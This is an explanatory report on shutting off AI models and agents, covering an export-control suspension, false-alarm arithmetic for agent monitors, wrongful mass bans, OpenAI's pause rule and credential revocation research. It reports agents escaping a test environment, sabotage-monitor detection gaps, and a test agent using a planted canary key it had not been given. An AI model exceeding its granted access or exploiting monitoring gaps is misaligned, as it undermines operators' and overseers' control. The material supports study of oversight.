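### The agents kept their credentials

Anthropic cut off access to two models without revoking its customers' credentials. Willison received an error for an unavailable model, not a rejected key. The same key still worked with Opus 4.8, and nobody needed a new key on 1 July.

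An operator whose agent ran on Fable 5 could therefore get it working again on another model within minutes. A model cutoff is fairly mild for honest operators when a good substitute exists. It is also a weak way to stop a dangerous agent, because an attacker can switch just as easily and keep using any credentials the agent has stolen.

Revoking credentials would have stopped particular customers more firmly, but it wouldn't have solved Anthropic's problem. A key identifies the customer who pays for it but doesn't show the citizenship of the people who use it. Anthropic could switch off whatever it liked but had no list of targets, unlike Microsoft in the No-IP case, which had a list but could not handle the traffic it had to filter.

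### Rozenshtein's criticism and the replies to it

Three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had a plausible legal basis for it but no proper standard for when to use such a power. The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence, takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

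*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the strength of the legal case depends on what the government was controlling. Export law best fits a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5. Controlling the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

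The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are exports. The regulations cover information necessary to develop certain controlled items, including software for cyberattacks, so detailed instructions for an attack might qualify. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but the government could justify blocking all foreign access only if it also showed that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers.

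The most doubtful theory is that any use of the model is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software running on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to such use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Rozenshtein called the result a "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to set standards and a process. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had relied on, whether it had judged other models by the same test, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). No published rule answered these questions when Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the order.

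The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Rozenshtein concedes too much, because the government may have lacked the power altogether. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it. That weakens a possible government reply, that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Lutnick's letter also named only the two models, not any particular outputs that might be dangerous. These are strong points against the ban on foreigners inside the United States, which depends on the deemed-export rule.

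Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the government on the grounds that officials who fear a leak should stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. On this view, a fast and sweeping order is how the system is meant to work. This answers complaints about speed well, but it doesn't address Rozenshtein's main point, because an emergency order can be fast and still specify what the company must do to have it lifted.

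Anthropic's position is close to Rozenshtein's. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but says it should do so through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Legion's lawsuit might have produced a ruling on the government's power, but Legion dropped it once access returned. Its lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, warned that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

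### Would checking nationality have helped?

Checking every user's nationality would let a provider cut off only the foreigners covered by the next order of this kind, but that could still be most of its users. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 20 million are US citizens or permanent residents. A total shutdown cuts off all 100 million, and a perfect nationality check would reduce that to 80 million.

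A real check would make mistakes, and one that wrongly rejected 2% of the people who qualify would cut off 400,000 of them. If it also wrongly accepted 0.1% of the foreigners, 80,000 would get through, and each admission might violate the order. A provider that fears prosecution would tighten the check and reject more Americans.

The check would also have done little to help the best-documented victims. Legion's Canadian developers and the British institute were foreign, so the order would have cut them off however precisely Anthropic applied it. The check would have helped Legion's American staff and GitHub's American customers.

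In return, all users would have to identify themselves. If the provider asked for proof of nationality only after receiving an order, people would lose access while it checked their documents. To avoid that gap, it would have to collect proof from all users in advance, even though most would never be subject to an order. People without suitable papers would be shut out, and thieves could target the large store of passport scans. Business customers would have to check their own staff, and perhaps the people their agents serve.

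The same records would make it easier to cut off other groups later. A government could deny a model to the citizens of one country within minutes, and it might face less resistance at home. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement in June because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. An order that spared every American customer might have lasted much longer than 18 days.

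The list of approved institutions avoided most of this, since the government had to vet only about a hundred organisations and could leave them to manage their own staff. But a small bookshop is unlikely to get onto such a list, and Lutnick could remove anyone on it.

The new classifier flags requests by behaviour, so it doesn't require checking users' nationality and works equally well against an American attacker. It also reduces privacy. According to GitHub's announcement, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days to run its classifiers, whereas none are kept for Copilot's other Claude models. When the classifier wrongly flags a request, the programmer gets that one answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

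## False alarms and wrongful cutoffs

A false alarm does far more damage when it cuts off a whole agent than when it diverts a single request. How many harmless agents lose access this way depends on how good the detector is and, though this is easier to forget, on how rare harmful agents are.

### Why most alarms can be false

The base rate (b) is the share of all agents that really are harmful. A detector's detection rate (d) is the share of harmful agents that it flags, and its false alarm rate (f) is the share of harmless agents that it flags. The bookseller whose agent has just stopped would want to know the precision, which is the share of flagged agents that really are harmful. It follows from the other three numbers:

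precision = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose 10 million agents are running and 100 of them are harmful. A detector that flags 99% of harmful agents and 0.1% of harmless ones would flag 99 harmful agents and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the provider cut off every flagged agent, just under 1% of the roughly 10,100 cutoffs would be correct.

For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could flag only 99 harmless agents. This is a false alarm rate of about 0.001%, or one in 101,000.

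| False alarm rate | Correct cutoffs | Wrongful cutoffs | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

Better detection would hardly help, since even a detector that caught all 100 harmful agents would have a precision of 1%. Worse detection is quite likely. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its sabotage monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks, and that only 8 of the attacks were caught all ten times and half were never caught. The attacks were specially designed, so they may have been harder to spot than most. With 50% detection, the provider in the example would still cut off 10,000 harmless agents and leave 50 harmful ones running.

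In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even if the detector catches all 20, a false alarm rate of 0.001% makes a third of the alarms false. At 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring the alarms long before that point. An automatic cutoff has the opposite weakness, because it keeps acting on false alarms no matter how many there are.

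A false alarm rate of 0.1% may be too pessimistic for a good monitor. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Even if all of those alerts were false, the false alarm rate would be at most 0.01% of runs.

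But an agent does many runs. If the bookshop's agent does 20 a day, or 600 a month, and one run in 10,000 sets off a false alarm, it has about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm each month. This assumes that false alarms are independent across runs. In practice, the same few unusual agents would probably set off the alarm repeatedly.

### When a cutoff is worth the risk

Cutting an agent off can be reasonable even when the alarm is probably false. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, although most fire alarms are false, because leaving is a minor inconvenience and staying could be dangerous.

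Let p be the probability that a flagged agent is harmful, H the harm that cutting it off would avert, and C the cost of cutting it off wrongly. On average the cutoff averts pH and costs (1 − p)C. It is worth making when pH is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose a wrongful cutoff costs a shop $500 in late parcels and refunds, and a harmful agent would steal $50,000 if it kept running. Cutting off a flagged agent then reduces total losses on average only if the chance that it is harmful is above 500 ÷ 50,500, or 0.99%. In the invented example, that chance is 0.98%, just below the threshold. Cutting off all the flagged agents would cost innocent operators about $5 million and save the fraudsters' victims about $4.95 million.

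H is easy to overestimate because it includes only the harm that the cutoff prevents. If a fraudster can move to another provider's model within minutes, the cutoff may prevent $1,000 of theft rather than $50,000. The threshold then rises to 33%.

C is easy to underestimate, especially for a provider whose customers bear most of it. A provider that counts only a $5 refund would cut off any agent with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful. The rule also offsets one person's losses with another's gains, and the shops that lose $500 may object even if the total balances.

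The provider can also wait for more evidence before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the problem as a choice of how long to wait after an alarm, since acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The optimal waiting time is often hard to put into practice, but in simulations a simpler, short-sighted version did better than common policies such as acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting works best when damage is slow, because an agent that can empty an account in a minute leaves little time to collect evidence.

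### Catastrophic harm and brief suspensions

The decision rule seems to lead to very different decisions when H is a catastrophe. Axios reports that several Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that rogue AI could destroy humanity. If a cutoff averts a loss of $1 trillion and a wrongful one costs $500, the threshold is one in two billion, so almost any suspicion justifies a cutoff.

This argument proves too much. In the invented example, an agent picked at random has a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful, which is 20,000 times the threshold. By its logic, the provider should switch off all 10 million agents without waiting for an alarm, and should never have deployed them.

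The mistake is to combine the probability of one kind of harm with the size of another. Most of the 100 harmful agents would presumably be committing fraud or sending spam. If H is a catastrophe, p has to be the probability that this agent would cause the catastrophe and that this cutoff would stop it.

The argument still applies after the mistake is corrected, though. If one harmful agent in a million could cause the catastrophe, the provider should leave unflagged agents alone but still cut off the flagged ones. If only one in a billion could, even the flagged agents fall below the threshold for a cutoff. Nobody has the evidence to tell these two cases apart, so the decision about flagged agents depends on a guess.

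The catastrophe argument is much stronger when there is specific evidence, such as agents having already escaped a test environment, as in the Hugging Face incident. Then p is no longer tiny, and the provider can justify stopping them without an astronomical H. Routine wrongful cutoffs may also add to the danger, because they give operators a reason to move to open-weight models, which no provider can switch off.

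A provider can avoid some of this guesswork by making wrongful cutoffs less expensive. If a half-hour suspension costs the bookshop $2 and would avert a $50,000 theft, the threshold for suspending an agent falls to a 0.004% chance that it is harmful. A flagged agent with a 1% chance of being harmful is far above that, so an alarm too weak to justify closing an account may easily justify a pause.

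The reply works only if the pause stays short, and its length depends on how many other agents the provider has paused. If 20 reviewers split the 10,099 flagged agents and spent ten minutes on each, they would need about ten and a half working days, and the last shop in the queue would lose two weeks. OpenAI's own pauses after the Hugging Face incident also lasted longer than half an hour. It stopped many of its research runs at once in July and still had a significant number on hold on 18 August because it wanted to move them to more secure systems first.

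Even a short pause can stop an agent partway through an order, which somebody then has to sort out by hand.

### When one faulty rule applies to everyone

An average false alarm rate doesn't show how the false alarms are spread over time. With 10 million agents, a rate of 0.1% a day could mean 10,000 wrongful cutoffs every day, or none for 999 days and then all 10 million on the thousandth. Because software applies the same rule in every case, a flaw in it affects all cases with the relevant feature, and sometimes all cases, whereas a group of human reviewers will make different mistakes about different people.

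Cloudflare's bot detection failed on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare gives each request a bot score, which its customers can use to block automated visitors. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which made a file used by the bot-detection software too large for the software to handle. Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes on every machine in its network to react quickly to new attacks, so the faulty version spread just as quickly.

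Requests failed with errors on Cloudflare's newer system for relaying traffic, while every request on the older one got a bot score of zero. Cloudflare (2025) acknowledged that customers with rules to block bots would have seen "large numbers of false positives", but gave no count. Customers on the older system who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

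Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. In fact, the query was sometimes producing a good file and sometimes a bad one. An AI provider whose monitor suddenly flagged thousands of agents could easily make the same mistake, and it might respond by cutting off more of them.

Microsoft's Entra login service had a similar failure in April 2025. According to SOCRadar, a security company, Microsoft had mistakenly logged some users' login tokens. When it invalidated the tokens, it set off false alerts about leaked passwords, which locked people out. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that some of the affected accounts had passwords that weren't used anywhere else, so a leak was unlikely.

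Microsoft said the lockouts happened during a five-hour period on 20 April and affected a small percentage of users, but at least one seems to have happened a day earlier. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) traces a Saturday-morning lockout to 05:01 UTC, when an automatic component cancelled the account's existing logins. Microsoft had added the component to the author's organisation less than a minute before, and the author had never heard of it.

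A failure at Discord, a chat platform, took longer to come to light. Discord's software compares uploaded images with known harmful material. Because similar-looking images can produce false matches, a staff member reviews each match, and the system should only pause the user's uploads in the meantime. From May 2026, a bug banned the whole account instead and kept the ban in place even after staff cleared the image.

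A Discord bug wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts before a weekend in early July, and about 200 more that weekend over pictures with grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) adds spreadsheets to the list. Discord apologised and said it had unbanned everyone affected, but a note that users attached to its announcement disputes this, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026).

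The earlier bans averaged more than a hundred a day, which is hard to notice on a platform with over 200 million monthly users. The grid pictures probably exposed the bug because people could see what the pictures had in common. The bug banned about 0.004% of users. At the same rate, 420 of the 10 million agents in the invented example would be wrongly cut off, still four times as many as would be correctly cut off. Discord's overall rate of wrongful bans must be higher, because this figure covers only one bug over about two months.

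OpenAI wrongly suspended an unknown number of accounts on 5 June 2026, affecting services that included Codex, its coding agent. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's updates, which show that work on the problem began at 13:26 UTC and that OpenAI marked it as resolved at 16:09. OpenAI was still finding more affected users at 21:19, and it closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after work began.

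OpenAI gave no cause, so it isn't certain that one faulty rule was to blame. It also had to repair the subscriptions and credits of people whose accounts it had already restored. A complete list of the people it had suspended would have made the repair much quicker, but apparently it didn't have one.

When a provider wrongly cuts off many users at once, one correction can restore them all, but someone cut off by an isolated mistake has to get the provider's attention alone. On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted that Google had banned his account while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's agentic coding app. Millions of people saw the post, a Google DeepMind employee promised to help, and Noah had the account back within a day. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, notes that most people in the same situation have only the appeal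 form.

Google called the ban "a mistake on our part", blamed its automatic protection against account hijacking and denied any connection with AI use. Google says people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity normally get a warning and then lose only that service. That is reassuring about deliberate enforcement, but a false hijacking alarm can still lock somebody out of email, photos and the password resets for other services. In the decision rule, C is therefore much larger for a whole Google account than for one coding tool.

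Companies reply that people make mistakes too. Meta gave AI more control over bans and appeals in March 2026, and more than 60,000 people have signed a petition for an explanation of its bans and for human review of appeals. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesman said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than staff and catch 10% more violations. The spokesman also said that older tools had banned the five accounts reporters asked about. Meta may well be right on average. But 13% fewer mistakes per decision can still mean more mistakes in total if the tools make more decisions, and the average doesn't show the risk of a day like Cloudflare's.

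### What appeals reveal

Providers rarely publish what share of their bans are correct, but some publish appeal figures. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals, and 42,000 overturned bans.

The 42,000 are 0.4% of all bans and nearly 11% of the appeals. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless accounts that Anthropic banned, and it can't be calculated from these figures because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of harmless accounts. The figures give a rough idea of precision, the share of bans that were correct. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, precision was 99.6%. If the people who never appealed were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were wrong and precision was 89%. The true figure is probably in between, since innocent people have more reason to appeal,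 but some will have given up or never seen the form.

Even 89% is far above the 1% in the invented example, probably because ordinary rule-breaking, such as opening fake accounts, is much more common than the serious harm in that example. A provider with a good record on bans can still have a terrible record when it looks for the few agents that might break into another company.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that cites the company's figures, reports that 52,000 users appealed and 1,700 succeeded. Bans rose about eightfold from one half-year to the next, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them.

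### The Avalanche classifier

Police and prosecutors have faced the same problem with domain names. Avalanche was a criminal hosting service that supported 21 families of malware until an international operation dismantled it in November 2016. Infected computers looked for instructions at domain names that the malware generated by formula, up to thousands a day. Researchers had worked out the formulas, so the authorities could predict the names, about 850,000 a year, and block them in advance.

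Most of these names were unregistered, so blocking them hurt nobody. But a few thousand a year already had owners, some of them innocent. One formula produced arbres.com ("arbres" is French for "trees"). Prosecutors had to decide by hand which of the registered names to seize.

In *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (2020), Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues built a classifier to do some of this work. It used 36 features, such as a domain's age, the length of its registration and signs of regular visitors. The researchers compared its output with the investigators' decisions from the 2017 and 2018 rounds, leaving out domains that security organisations had already taken over. That left 2,542 domains from 2017, of which 45% were malicious, and 1,416 from 2018, of which 28% were malicious.

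| Test of the classifier | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on 2017, used on 2018 | 84.3% | 12.4% | 70.8% |
| With some 2018 cases added and people reviewing doubtful domains | 97.6% | 2.3% | 94.3% |

Using the model trained only on 2017 data would have meant seizing about 126 legitimate domains in 2018, along with 306 malicious ones. The model had scored 93.4% in tests on other domains from 2017, so one year's change in behaviour was enough to make it unreliable, and AI agents probably change faster than domain owners do.

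To get the better result, people first classified 15% of the 2018 domains to retrain the model and then checked those it couldn't classify confidently. This still saved 66% of the manual work. In the 2019 round, which used the model's predictions in practice, the saving was 77%, but the researchers couldn't measure the model's accuracy fairly because it had influenced the decisions. Lowering the tolerated error rate from 2% to 0.5% would leave more work for investigators, because the model could then decide only 36% of the domains without them.

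The improved system's 94% precision depends heavily on the base rate. With the same detection and false positive rates on the 10 million agents in the invented example, it would catch 97 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 230,000 others. Its precision would fall to 0.04%.

Most of the legitimate domains the model got wrong were young, because malicious domains are usually young too. A similar detector for agents might wrongly flag new businesses most often. Agent providers will also rarely have as much time as the investigators, who knew the domain names up to a year before the malware would use them and could examine the doubtful cases carefully.

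### A harmless agent that used a planted key

Security teams sometimes look for a signal that harmless users never give, such as the use of a canary credential, a fake key left where an intruder might find it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so anybody who does is presumably an attacker. If that held for AI agents, the false alarm rate could come close to zero, and precision would be high even with very few attackers.

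*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested this idea in November 2026 on a mock records service with invented data. In the largest of its four studies, a small AI model tried to export the records in 60 sessions, 20 under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Successful exports | Attackers cut off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The service leaks a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The leak is closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
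| A canary key replaces the leak | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak alone protected the records, and the canary only added a way to identify the attacker and cut it off. In another test, on Google Cloud, an alert from a decoy login page got the attacking client blocked within about 0.3 seconds of the login, while a separate harmless client completed all 100 of its requests.

Ghifiardi ran groups of attacking agents alongside one legitimate agent, and the false positive occurred in one of these runs. The legitimate agent already had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened a debugging page, found the canary key there and used that instead, so the system cut it off.

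Whether this cutoff was wrongful is debatable. The agent had no harmful purpose, so the cutoff is a false positive if the aim is to catch attackers. But the agent used a key that nobody had given it, and a company might reasonably want to stop an agent that does that. The cutoff was also a mild one, a suspension, because the blocks in these experiments last 15 minutes and leave the client's own key valid. Ghifiardi recommends that kind of response, arguing that AI agents make canaries less than conclusive.

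This is very little evidence. Ghifiardi ran the group test four times, once with a script instead of an AI model. Of the three legitimate agents that ran on a model, one took the bait, one saw it and left it alone, and one ran out of time. If the three runs were comparable, a standard 95% confidence interval for how often a legitimate agent takes the bait would run from about 1% to 91%. The models were also small (4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters), and larger ones may be better at using only the key they have.

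The result makes it unsafe to assume that canaries never raise false alarms. It also suggests another way errors could come in batches, since agents running on the same model would probably all pick up a stray key.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure the company set after the Hugging Face incident for staff to follow when they can't tell whether an alarm is real. Simple detectors monitor the model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem.

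If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to "conclusively determine" that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The pause rule favours needless pauses over missed attacks. Staff who are 95% sure that an alarm is false still have to pause the agent, because 95% isn't conclusive. By the decision rule, that makes sense if pausing during a real attack would avert at least 19 times as much harm as a needless pause causes. The ratio is probably much higher for agents that might break into another company, so the pause rule looks sensible for them, but it may not be for an agent that books couriers.

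During the half hour, the rule makes the opposite error more likely, because the agents keep running while people investigate. Including the time allowed for the alert, a dangerous agent could keep running for about an hour. A cutoff at that point would have been soon enough to interrupt the Hugging Face break-in, but a faster attack could be over by then.

The staff can also be confidently wrong, as they were about the warning of 27 June. The new rule should help because it requires stronger evidence before they dismiss an alarm, but they still have to judge when the evidence is conclusive.

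In August the rule applied to OpenAI's own work. The monitoring covered training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of OpenAI's upcoming Astra models with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

The same rule could turn a batch of false alarms into a mass suspension if it were applied to customers' agents. If the detector flagged all 10,099 agents in the invented example at once, 20 reviewers taking ten minutes per agent could clear about 60 in half an hour. They would have to pause the other 10,000 or so, nearly all harmless. Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which could remove the half hour when somebody might notice the detector's mistake.

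## Harm to agents and services that depend on a revoked credential

Revoking a credential can harm people who were not under suspicion, even when the agent that held it was correctly flagged. Agents pass work and authority to other agents, so revoking one credential can stop a chain of agents that depend on it, sometimes halfway through a payment.

Suppose the bookseller now has four agents. It authorises agent A to handle orders and agent B to handle returns. A and B both authorise agent C to book courier collections, and C authorises agent D to check addresses. Each of these five delegations can be withdrawn.

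### Which agents should stop

If the bookseller retires her order system and withdraws A's delegation to C, nothing else should stop, because C still has authority from B, and D still has authority from C. Software that treats delegations as a tree would wrongly revoke C and then everything below it (a tree cascade), and the shop could no longer collect returns.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a formula for the correct result. Let G be the whole graph, e the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) the set of agents that can be reached by following arrows from the top. The agents that should lose their authority are:

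reach(G) − reach(G without e)

An agent should stop only if every path from the bookseller to that agent used the withdrawn delegation. Without A's delegation to C, the bookseller can still reach all four agents, so none of them should stop.

| Withdrawn delegation | Agents that should stop | Agents a tree cascade stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to C | None | C and D |
| B to C | None | C and D |
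| C to D | D | D |
| A to C and B to C together | C and D | C and D |

The formula applies only when one valid delegation is enough for C to act. If the shop lets C act only when both A and B approve, withdrawing A's approval should stop C. The formula also doesn't apply if a thief has C's own key, because C should then be revoked no matter who authorised it.

A tree cascade is correct when the delegations form a tree, and it does unnecessary harm only when agents are shared. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which each new version of an agent has exactly one parent. Revoking an ancestor stops all its descendants except any that get fresh authority from an independent source.

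Revocation can also stop too few agents. Suppose B doesn't exist and D belongs to another company. Withdrawing A's delegation should now stop both C and D, but software that checks only the bookshop's own records stops C and leaves D running.

Working out which agents a revocation should affect takes two searches of the delegation graph, or about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Getting a complete graph is harder, because each company may know only about its own delegations. VERA has companies sign a record of every delegation so that any service can check the result for itself. This works only if companies don't sign false records, and VERA doesn't address how quickly news of a revocation reaches everyone.

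### Withdrawing several delegations at once

The last row of the table matters most for mass revocation. Together, the two withdrawals remove both of C's sources of authority, so C and D should stop. Neither withdrawal should stop anything on its own, so software that works out the two answers separately and combines them would leave C and D running. The software has to either remove all the withdrawn delegations from the graph before it searches, or handle them in sequence and update the graph after each one.

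Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut on 200 random graphs of 80 agents, withdrawing two to four delegations at a time from shared agents. In 21% of nearly 40,000 cases, the shortcut left at least one agent running that should have stopped. It missed five agents at worst and only 0.24 on average, but even one missed agent could matter during an attack.

### How common shared agents are

VERA's main test used LangGraph, a software kit for building agents. The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, for 500 recorded runs. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one authoriser. The researchers then picked 320 withdrawals in which the shared agent still had another authoriser. In all 320 cases, VERA kept the agent running, while a tree cascade revoked it.

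The result follows from how the cases were chosen, so it confirms that the software works but gives little evidence of how often a cascade would do harm. The 20 repeats were also identical by design, so the 320 cases probably include only 16 different ones.

Across all 1,960 withdrawals, a tree cascade stopped exactly the right agents 35.7% of the time, and a cascade confined to one company's records did so 49% of the time. The confined cascade missed agents in all 880 cases where an agent at another company should have been stopped. The researchers designed these workflows themselves, so real ones may share agents more or less often.

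The researchers also extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs had a step with more than one parent. They could test only the 18 graphs without loops, where a cascade gave the wrong answer for 55% of the connections. The graphs show which steps can follow which, but a step doesn't necessarily get its authority from the one before it.

In larger random graphs, the cascade from a single withdrawn delegation wrongly stopped an average of between 5.9 agents in graphs of 100 (about 6%) and 79.7 in graphs of 2,000 (about 4%). The cascade did some harm every time, but only because the method used to generate these graphs gives almost every agent several authorisers. On other random graphs, it did harm in 64% to 100% of cases, depending on how the researchers chose the delegation to withdraw. They call these stress tests and don't claim that real networks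 look like this.

### When the problem is bad data

VERA's formula can be too lenient if A was misbehaving. Suppose a fraudster has fed A false addresses and A has already passed them to C. C still has valid authority from B, so the formula leaves C running, and C books collections from the wrong places.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, therefore track which agents have read what. When an alert names a faulty output, their system follows it forward and stops only the work that used it. They tested this on a smart home in which an assistant reads a device schedule, answers questions and switches a lamp, while a separate agent controls two other devices without reading the schedule. The researchers corrupted the schedule and raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant started work. These are averages over five runs:

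| Response to the alarm | Faulty lamp commands | Faulty answers | Commands from the separate agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, lamp access only | 0 | about 33 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule didn't help because the assistant had already read it. Blocking all device commands protected the lamp but also stopped the separate agent, which had done nothing wrong.

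Airlock's full quarantine did no better here than stopping the whole team, because the error had spread through the assistant's memory into all its later answers, leaving no healthy work to save. In other workflows, Airlock kept 68 to 96 percentage points more of the healthy work than other methods that let nothing faulty through.

Airlock requires that every message and action pass through its own software and that the alert identify the right source. It also assumes that the faulty agents aren't trying to evade it.

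### Agents stopped in the middle of a task

Even if a revocation stops the right agents, it may stop them partway through a task. Suppose a bookshop's agent charges a customer's card and loses its credentials before it can record the payment. A replacement agent finds the order marked unpaid and charges the customer again. If the first agent has locked the last copy of a book for that order, nobody else can buy it until the lock expires or somebody releases it by hand.

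Some actions that an agent requested continue after its credential is revoked. For example, a courier that checked the credential when it accepted a collection request may not check again before sending a van. The van may then arrive for a parcel that nobody has packed.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists ways authority can outlast the agent that had it, including queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials that the agent obtained for its helpers. Revoking the agent's first token or cancelling its task may leave all of these in place. In MCP and A2A, two common protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, cancellation is a request, which a service can acknowledge while the work continues.

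Their remedy is a fence, which is a check at the service at the moment an action would take effect. They compared three responses to an action that an agent had already scheduled:

| Response | Runs | Late action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel the task | 2 | Went through in both |
| Cancel and retire the agent's source of authority | 1 | Went through |
| Cancel, retire the authority and add a fence | 2 | Refused in both |

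The runs used dummy actions on a local test system, with no real courier or bank. They show why the fence makes a difference, but not how often real services would let a late action through.

The fence can make things worse for an innocent operator. If it refuses the courier booking after the payment has gone through, the customer has paid for a book that won't arrive. Zhu and Wang's method can move shared work to another valid source of authority, so B's returns could continue after somebody cuts off A. But it doesn't reverse completed actions or finish the interrupted job. A provider that suspects theft will want everything to stop at once, while one that is routinely retiring an old credential could let agents finish what they've started.

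### Confirming that a revocation took effect

An administrator may also believe that a revocation is complete when it has reached only some services. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message about it, and gets an acknowledgement from a receiver. The receiver then stores the message, the gateways that check agents' requests begin to refuse them, and finally no forbidden action takes effect. A status of "delivered" means only that the receiver has acknowledged the message, which is the third stage.

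Researchers built a system with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and cut the link between the second receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation as usual, but its gateways did not receive it. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 test calls still went through, and each one created a file or a database record. A second set of machines gave identical results. Once the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused every call.

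The researchers broke the link on purpose, and 112 is the number of calls they had assigned to those four gateways, so the 50% doesn't estimate how often revocations fail. The experiment shows that an acknowledgement can't rule out such a failure.

They repeated the test with a live agent on a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. After a working revocation, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 calls, all of which went through, and 145 changes to files or databases followed.

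A partial revocation could be worse for the bookshop than a complete one. If the courier's gateway receives the revocation message but the payment gateway doesn't, the agent can keep charging customers but can't send their books. The administrator, who has seen an acknowledgement, may have no reason to look for the fault.

### Let's Encrypt, 2020

Mass revocations of website certificates show what happens when many people depend on credentials that the issuer has to withdraw quickly. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain, under rules they set with browser makers in the CA/Browser Forum. If an authority breaks certain rules when it issues a certificate, it has to revoke it within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault, even if nobody has misused it.

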